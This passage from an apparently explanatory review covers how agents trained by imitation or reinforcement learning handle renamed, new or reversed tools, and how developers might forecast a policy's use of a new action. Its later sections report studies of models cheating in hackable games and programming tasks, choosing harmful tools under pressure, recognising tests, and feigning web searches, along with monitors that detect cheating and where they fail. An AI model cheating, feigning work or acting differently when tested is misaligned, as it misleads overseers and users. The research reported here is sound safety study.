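| Small additions to a name | 29.3 | 76.7 | 90.6 |
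| Synonyms in a name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Random code as a name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name with its old use forbidden | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| New shortcut tool | 28.7 | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| All tools and questions moved to medicine | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Random tool names such as "Tool_a2fb" force the model to use the description, and the agent trained with reinforcement learning handled them much better. The test is a little easier than it looks because the other 11 tools kept their names, so the model could partly find the right tool by elimination. The move to medicine is stricter in this respect because it replaced every tool, but each new tool still had an exact counterpart among the old ones.

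In the forbidden-name test, the researchers kept a familiar tool's name but rewrote its description. For example, the distance tool returned only the distance between Beijing and Shanghai, while a new tool with a different name did its old job. The imitation-trained agent still made 8 to 23 percent of its calls to the forbidden tool, compared with 2 to 8 percent for the untrained model and 0.1 to 6 percent after reinforcement learning.

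After reinforcement learning, the agent almost never called the forbidden coordinates tool, but it answered only 73.5 percent of the questions correctly. It had answered 91.7 percent correctly in the synonym test, where a tool with the same new name completely replaced the old one. Leaving an obsolete tool on the list may therefore lower accuracy even if the agent doesn't call it.

Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the two agents to the penalty for failed calls, which they argue forces a model to read descriptions. This explanation is incomplete because names and descriptions always agreed during training, so an agent that looked only at names would have earned the same reward. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which was 30 times as high for imitation and may have erased more of the original model's ability to follow descriptions. The paper gives only one learning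 rate for each method, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

The results also differ from those of Carta and colleagues. Their agent was trained with reinforcement learning too, but it did no better than chance after they replaced its commands with synonyms. It saw only the commands, while Lv and colleagues' agent also had a description of each tool, which stayed in the input when the tool's name changed.

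### Shortcuts and reversed tools

The shortcut test comes closest to adding a useful new action to a familiar set. In training, the agent had to use one tool to turn a phone number into a name and another to turn the name into coordinates. The researchers added a tool that did both in one call, and did the same for two other pairs of tools. The old tools still worked, so an agent could ignore the shortcut and still get the right answer.

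The imitation-trained agent used the shortcuts for about 1 percent of its calls. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 4 to 15 percent, depending on the shortcut. The untrained model already used them for 6 to 28 percent of its calls, so reinforcement learning seems to have preserved a tendency that imitation almost removed, though Lv and colleagues present the result as a success for reinforcement learning. The untrained model answered most questions wrongly, however, so not all of its shortcut calls were sensible.

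The benefit was also small. With the most popular shortcut, the agent trained with reinforcement learning made 2.49 calls per question, and 0.36 of these (14.5 percent) were to the new tool. If each of those calls had replaced two old ones, the agent would have saved 0.36 calls per question. It saved 0.19, and its accuracy fell from 91.4 to 87.7 percent.

Both agents failed when the researchers reversed the order in which tools supply information. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number back to a name. In the test, a name led to a phone number. The descriptions explained the new order, but both agents often planned as if the old one still applied. The imitation-trained agent's score of 39.7 percent may overstate how well the method works, because three earlier versions from the same training run scored only 13 to 17 percent.

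These results come from one small model from 2024 and a dozen simple tools. However, Lv and colleagues also replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both agents. They found the same pattern when they changed names or had the tool return errors.

### Varying the tools during training

If fixed names cause the problem, varying them in training should help. Lv and colleagues tested this in imitation learning by altering 30 percent of the training examples. They reworded names and descriptions, added unexpected errors and included questions the agent could not solve. On the ticket-price version of the forbidden-name test, the ordinary imitation-trained agent lost 50 percent of its usual accuracy. An agent trained with all three kinds of variation lost 4 percent, and one trained with rewording alone lost 15 percent.

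In *MetaToolAgent*, Fang, Mayer and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick the right tool for a request, showing each request several times with different random sets of alternative tools. Similar random subsets kept Jain and colleagues' policies from memorizing tools. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 13 of 16 comparisons, by up to 6 percentage points. The paper presents it as a way to generalize to unseen tools, but its results table does not report results for those tools separately. All the models were also small and already old.

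### Trying a tool before relying on it

A tool's description can't cover everything, so an agent may learn more by calling the tool. In another of Lv and colleagues' tests, a tool returned an error message that named its replacement. The agent trained with reinforcement learning answered 89 to 90 percent of questions correctly. The imitation-trained agent answered 49 to 65 percent correctly and sometimes continued as if the failed call had worked.

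Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, trained models to experiment deliberately with tools. In the first stage of their method, ToolMaster, a model imitates solutions in which a stronger model tests the available tools, observes the results and then solves the problem, correcting its mistakes along the way. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers in the right format. The first stage used 1,500 problems and the second used 800.

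Gao and colleagues also tested whether an agent avoids unfamiliar tools when familiar ones are available. They sorted tools into three groups by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools, then selected 330 questions that required tools from all three groups. An agent trained on solutions without trials called tools from the most familiar group too often, while the ToolMaster agent called the three groups about equally often. ToolMaster also improved accuracy more on questions that needed an unfamiliar tool than on questions that needed only familiar ones.

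On a benchmark similar to the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 66.4 percent of problems with the full ToolMaster method and 61.5 percent when its training examples contained no trials or self-correction. On other benchmarks, ToolMaster's lead depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat the best alternative by 17 percentage points on questions about a film database and by 3 points on questions that require combining several tools. With the newer Qwen3-8B, it led by only about 1 point on each, perhaps because that model already used unfamiliar tools well.

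Experimenting with a tool is risky if it deletes files or sends messages. Gao and colleagues warn that an agent trained to explore unknown tools could change real data, and they recommend using a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.

### Which tools an agent tries

Trials also take time, and an agent with hundreds of tools can't test them all. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 473 functions that an agent can call. The agent has to request descriptions of the apps and their functions, so it is unlikely to use a new function correctly before looking it up. It has 40 turns to finish a task.

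The 90 training tasks never required Amazon or Gmail, but 417 of the test tasks did, and the other 168 did not. An agent that had learned to search for songs in Spotify could use what it knew to search for products in Amazon if it recognized that the two functions do similar things.

Fang and colleagues recorded the GRPO-trained agent's internal activations at the end of each call. Activations for calls to the same app were close together, even when one call searched and another deleted, while those for calls that did the same job in different apps were far apart. When the agent needed an unseen tool, it often tried unrelated tools before it found a useful one.

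GRPO may encourage pointless tool calls because it gives every call in an attempt the same credit. If an agent makes ten pointless calls and then succeeds, training raises the probability of all ten.

ToolCompass adds a second goal to the usual training. A language model first sorts the training tools by function into classes such as searching, deleting and sending. For each class k, the program keeps a prototype μ_k, a running average of the directions that represent calls of that class. If z is the direction for a new call, the probability that it belongs to class k is

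p(k | z) = exp(μ_k · z / τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j · z / τ),

where τ is 0.4. Training raises this probability for the correct class. Suppose there are only two classes, and a call in Spotify has a product of 0.8 with the search prototype and 0.2 with the delete prototype. The probability of "search" is then 82 percent, and training moves the call closer to other searches, whatever app they belong to. A further term pushes different classes apart. The prototypes are no longer needed after training, so the finished agent runs at the same speed.

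The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks that agents completed. The first four rows are for Qwen3.5-9B after different kinds of training. The remaining models had no training on AppWorld.

| | Familiar apps | Tasks needing Amazon or Gmail |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| GRPO with ToolCompass | 78.2 | 70.0 |
| MatchTIR | 75.6 | 58.3 |
| ToolMaster | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
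| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.8 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.2 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.3 | 54.9 |

ToolCompass raised success by 8.9 points on tasks with unseen tools and by 7.3 points on other tasks. With the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it helped more with familiar apps (12.3 points) than with unseen ones (7.9 points). Much of the improvement therefore comes from better tool use in general.

A comparison of training goals on the smaller model gives stronger evidence that the arrangement of the representations matters for new tools. Training the network with a standard classifier to identify each call's function raised success with familiar apps from 58.3 to 69.1 percent, but only from 56.8 to 57.3 percent with unseen ones, so learning to label familiar calls correctly did little by itself to help the agent with unfamiliar ones. ToolCompass used the same labels and reached 64.8 percent with unseen apps.

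Variation did not help in this setting. When Fang and colleagues added Lv and colleagues' varied training examples to GRPO, success with unseen tools fell from 56.8 to 51.6 percent. ToolMaster was less than 1 point better than plain GRPO with either model. Both comparisons come from a competing team that had to adapt the methods to a different benchmark.

### Fewer calls and worse results

MatchTIR rewards each call according to how well it matches a reference solution, which discourages wasted calls. With this method, success rose from 70.8 to 75.6 percent on tasks with familiar apps but fell from 61.2 to 58.3 percent on tasks with unseen apps. The drop is only 12 tasks out of 417 and could be chance, but Fang and colleagues found the same reversal with the smaller model and with both models on a second benchmark.

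Call counts on tasks with unseen apps suggest why. The GRPO agent averaged 31.6 calls per task, the ToolCompass agent 26.5 and the MatchTIR agent 20.9. A language model judged which calls were useful trials, meaning plausible attempts that revealed something new about a tool. The MatchTIR agent made 4.2 useful trials per task, against 10.5 for GRPO and 12.6 for ToolCompass. ToolCompass also cut useless trials from 12.8 to 4.1. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 86 percent of a sample, so small differences in these counts would mean little, but the differences here are large.

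In one task, the agent had to buy a pair of earbuds and choose the cheaper way to gift-wrap them. Amazon's own wrapping cost $5, and a separate wrapper cost $10. The gift-wrapping function returned an error because the earbuds were not in the cart yet, so the agent could infer that it had to add them first. The ToolCompass agent completed the order in 29 calls, 14 of them useful trials. The GRPO agent found the same prices but spent 16 of its 35 calls on unrelated or repeated requests and never finished. The MatchTIR agent stopped after 15 calls without trying to check out.

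A reference solution contains no mistakes, so an agent that imitates it closely gets little practice learning from errors. This matters less with familiar tools, where the agent already knows what comes next.

### In what sense the tools are new

Amazon and Gmail were new to these agents only in that training on AppWorld had not required them. Pretraining, the model's earlier training on huge amounts of text, almost certainly included text about both and probably included code for searching products and sending email. Fang and colleagues suggest that some commercial models did well on familiar apps because their training data already covered similar ones. The same explanation likely applies to Qwen3.5 and the held-out apps.

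The untrained models in the table had not learned to use any of the apps through AppWorld training, yet their success was 3 to 15 points lower on tasks with Amazon or Gmail, so those tasks are probably harder regardless of whether the tools are new. The GRPO agent's drop of 10 points is within that range, so unfamiliar tools may have had little to do with it. MatchTIR's drop of 17 points is larger than any untrained model's, which supports the view that its training made the agent worse at handling new tools.

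Gao and colleagues' similarity scores are finer than a split into seen and unseen tools, but they also compare new tools only with those used in fine-tuning. A tool could have documentation unlike anything in the fine-tuning set and still resemble thousands of programs from pretraining. Replacing tool names with random codes removes the information in the names, but the descriptions still mention familiar things such as coordinates and phone numbers. Only a design like Headless-AD, which uses random embeddings, removes all of this prior knowledge.

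A model can also know what a tool does without being able to use it well. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B a Python interpreter. The model had seen plenty of Python in pretraining, but with the tool its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 51.9 to 18.0 percent. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, it reached 86.0 percent. Its average on three broader sets of questions, including science, also rose, from 38.7 percent with the tool before training to 53.2 percent after. The experiment tested new subjects with the same tool, so it shows that skill with one tool can carry over to other tasks, which is easier than transferring it to another tool.

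Pretraining helps most when a new tool works as its name and description suggest. Fine-tuning can add other expectations. When Lv and colleagues reversed their tools, the model without fine-tuning lost 31 percent of its usual accuracy, while both fine-tuned agents lost 52 percent. The fine-tuned agents still answered more questions correctly, but they had also learned an order of calls that no longer worked.

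## Forecasting what a policy will do with a new action

Lv and colleagues let their agents use the reversed tools and found that the agents mishandled them. A developer would usually like to know how a policy will use a potentially damaging action before enabling it. Three forecasts matter: whether the policy will choose the action, whether that choice will help with the task, and what goal the choice will reveal.

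Suppose the designers reward the kitchen robot for a clear chopping board, because in training the only way to clear the board is to put the salad in the bowl. If they then let the robot open the waste bin, they might correctly forecast that it will do so in 90 percent of episodes and still not know whether it will throw away the peelings or the salad. If it throws away the salad, it earns as much reward as before, but the designers learn that they trained it to clear boards rather than make salads.

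### Results on held-out actions

The most direct evidence is how well the frozen policy handles actions that the designers kept out of training. For example, if the actions are tools and the policy uses 20 held-out ones without a failure, the designers can be 95 percent confident that it would fail with fewer than 14 percent of tools of the same kind. This calculation assumes the new tool is a random draw from the same collection, so it would not apply to a waste bin if the held-out tools were all knives. Jain and colleagues' policies did well with ramps at new angles but stacked blocks poorly when whole classes of shape were missing from training.

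Most of these tests also let the policy choose only among unseen actions. To forecast whether a policy will choose a new action over familiar ones, a developer could add one held-out action at a time to the familiar set and record the return and how often the policy chooses that action.

### Distance from the training actions

For Jain and colleagues' policies, a new tool's distance from the training tools roughly predicted failure. But a network may give some properties of a tool much more weight than others.

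Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these weights for agents that walk through mazes. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained many of them on a second object. They then placed two objects in each maze, using 276 pairs, and recorded which one each agent reached first. They also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history by simulating policy-gradient training on ten numbers, one for each colour and one for each shape.

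If an agent starts with no preferences, the model implies that training on object g gives another object x the relative value

value(x) / value(g) = (x · Mg) / (g · Mg),

where x and g are lists of ones and zeros that mark an object's colour and shape, and M is a fitted table of similarities. With their table, an agent trained on a red cross gives a blue cross 63 percent of the red cross's value and a red ring only 25 percent. Each differs from the red cross in one property, so a simple count of differences would have put them at the same distance.

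The model predicted the preferred object correctly in 88 percent of the cases with a clear preference, or 79 percent when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the same agents they used to fit the model, but the fit was almost as good for agents they had left out. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, and a version of the model that ignored the first stage of training was right in only 77 percent of cases rather than 88.

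All the agents had the same four moves throughout, so the study varied objects but not actions. Building a similar table for actions would require many trained agents and many trial additions, and the table would still have no entry for a property that none of those additions had.

### Disagreement between training runs

A developer can also repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance events, and check whether the resulting networks treat the new action the same way. In the earlier spoon example, the networks from the two runs treated the paring knife differently.

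D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but differ elsewhere. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

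Pairs of these networks gave different answers for 25 percent of ordinary photographs showing 113 kinds of object, and for 51 percent of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Part of the increase arose because the second set was harder (accuracy was 26 percent), and two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong answers. This is evidence about unfamiliar inputs rather than new actions, because the networks did not choose actions.

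Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found similar differences in agents that act. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Some preferred the line and others the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, and the agents had apparently learned to detect the line through different colour channels.

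They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found several behaviours that each appeared in only one agent. Comparing a few networks is therefore unlikely to reveal rare outcomes. If one training run in 500 produces an unusual policy, five runs have a 1 percent chance of including one, and 100 runs have an 18 percent chance.

Disagreement between networks is a useful warning that training has not determined what the policy will do. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has, because networks can agree about an action without having learned anything about it. With small starting weights, for example, every network will give a score near zero to an action that was always masked during training.

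### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Networks can also agree because they have all learned the same wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect a coin in CoinRun, a platform game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened with several seeds.

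In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key let agents open more chests. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem in terms of behaviour. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new situation, it is still capable of the intended task but acts in a way that fits a different goal, which also fitted its behaviour in training. The definition doesn't require the network to represent that goal.

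In one grid world, agents earn reward for apples and lose it when monsters catch them, and shields protect them from the monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the later, safer part of the game and did not make this mistake. More varied training also helped in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

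These experiments changed the agents' surroundings but not the actions available to them. Adding an action can also make two goals require different behaviour, as moving the coin did. Until the robot can open the bin, clearing the board and making a salad require the same behaviour. A developer could list the goals that fit the training record and ask what a competent agent would do with the new action under each. If the answers differ, the developer can't forecast the agent's behaviour from its success in training, and needs training episodes in which the goals require different behaviour. The list may still leave out the goal the agent actually learned.

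### Reading the score before enabling the action

If the network already computes a score for the action, the developer can read it without letting the agent act on it. The developer records ordinary episodes with the action blocked and calculates the probability p_t that the policy would have given it at each step t. For a policy that scores each action separately and samples from a softmax, the chance that it will use the action at least once in an episode is

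1 − average over recorded episodes of [ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T) ],

where T is the number of steps in the episode. This works because, until the first use, the policy chooses among the old actions in the same proportions as before. Small probabilities add up. An action with a probability of 0.1 percent at each of 1,000 steps has a 63 percent chance of being used.

The recordings become less reliable for forecasting after the agent first uses the new action, because it may then enter states it never reached before. A language model's ranking of the old tools depends on all the descriptions, so the developer would have to run the model with the new description in its input instead of relying on recordings.

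Another mistake would be to forecast the policy's actions from the critic, which many policy-gradient methods train alongside the policy. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest value to standing next to the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall passable, the agents walked straight through it all 114 times they reached it. Someone forecasting from the critic would have expected them to stop at the wall.

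*Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a signal in the hidden layers of the language model Qwen3.6-27B that tracks whether a task is going badly. On programming tasks, the signal was higher in runs where the model went on to cheat than in runs where it failed without cheating, and the difference appeared about five turns before the cheating. A monitor could use this warning to interrupt a task, but the warning appears only once the task is under way.

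*U-Space* (2026) tests whether hidden-layer activity can distinguish answers that cheat from honest answers to the same tasks, using 100 pairs and 33 ways of cheating. The models received finished answers, so they never chose to cheat. According to the paper, the method misses cheating that doesn't look strange.

### New ways to earn a flawed reward

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. If the reward is flawed, a new action may increase the reward while making the real outcome worse, which researchers call reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed rewards and also scored them on the reward the designers intended.

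Pan and colleagues trained agents to control the acceleration of some of the cars in a traffic simulation, rounding each command to the nearest multiple of a step size. Agents trained with smaller steps earned about as much of the flawed reward they were trained on, but less of the intended reward. Halving the step size keeps every old command available, so the agents with finer control could have driven like the others. Because each agent was trained at a single step size, the result shows what training can do with finer control, but not what a frozen policy would do if it were given more commands.

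Larger networks caused similar problems, sometimes abruptly. In a task that rewarded average speed instead of short journeys, agents with small networks let their cars merge onto a highway, but those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway would not have to slow down. Sudden shifts of this kind occurred with four of nine flawed rewards, so a smooth trend in smaller agents does not reliably predict what larger ones will do.

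Another set of experiments tested whether bad policies could be detected by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. In one traffic task, a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 89 percent of the time. In an epidemic simulation, the same detector did so only 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. These tests used only 10 to 23 policies each. The method would be even harder to apply to a new action, because the trusted policy has no experience with that action either.

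Language models may need time to discover a new way to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes games with built-in opportunities to cheat, including a version of Wordle with the solution hidden where the model can find it. Each model played 20 series of ten games and could remember earlier games in the series. Models often played several games before they first cheated, and then almost always cheated again. A test of one or two games would therefore have underestimated how much they cheat. Some series may have been more likely to lead to cheating from the start, so the high rate of repetition doesn't prove that cheating once makes a model more likely to cheat again.

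### Rehearsals with simulated tools

A developer can also offer the model a harmless imitation of the new tool. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did this with imitations of dangerous tools in 5,874 tasks, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each task had a safe tool and a harmful one, and the model was told that both would work but warned not to use the harmful one. When the researchers added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0 percent of the time.

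OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 percent when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3 percent when it had a harmless-sounding one, although the tool's function and the warnings were the same. A rehearsal with the tool under one name may therefore be a poor forecast for the same tool under another.

The safe tool always returned an error, so a model that used only that tool could never finish the task. The test therefore shows what a model does when the permitted tool fails, but the percentages don't predict how often it would misuse a dangerous tool in ordinary use, where the safe tool usually works.

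Models may also recognize such tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether recorded runs came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of runs as tests in every group of standard tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations.

Their alternative is to take real conversations with an older model, remove the last reply and have the new model write it. The rate of bad behaviour in these replies is the forecast for the new model. Across 60 forecasts for three OpenAI releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of bad behaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall. But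 among the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation beat that assumption for 8.

The largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system. They also warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in a model's abilities.

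A newly added tool could be such a change. The old conversations come from users who knew the assistant didn't have it, so they may contain few requests that call for it. In programming tasks, the simulated tools were realistic enough that a GPT-5.4 judge could not distinguish simulated runs from real ones. But the simulation drew on records of earlier tool calls, which don't exist for a new tool.

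Rare failures are particularly easy to underestimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train models so that developers can forecast their worst failures from a sample of prompts. It reports that before this training, the forecast of the highest failure probability on new prompts was too low in 67 of 70 cases. The researchers had anticipated these types of prompts, so an unexpected use of a new tool could be even harder to forecast.

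### Trying the same training on another model

A rehearsal doesn't have to use the model the developer plans to release. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to show one trait at a time, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured how their other traits changed. Some effects were surprising. For example, training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

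The researchers then compared ways to predict these side effects when the models learned from example answers. The best predictor was the result of the same training on the other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to show the trait, without training it, gave 0.58. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions from a description of the experiment reached about 0.35. When the three models predicted the effects on themselves, they got the direction right 60 percent of the time.

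The measurements covered question answering, not tool use. Still, they suggest that a developer who wants to know how a training method will affect the use of a new action should train a second model with that method and enable the action in a sandbox before asking any model for a forecast. This test may miss some effects, because side effects differed between models even when the training was the same.
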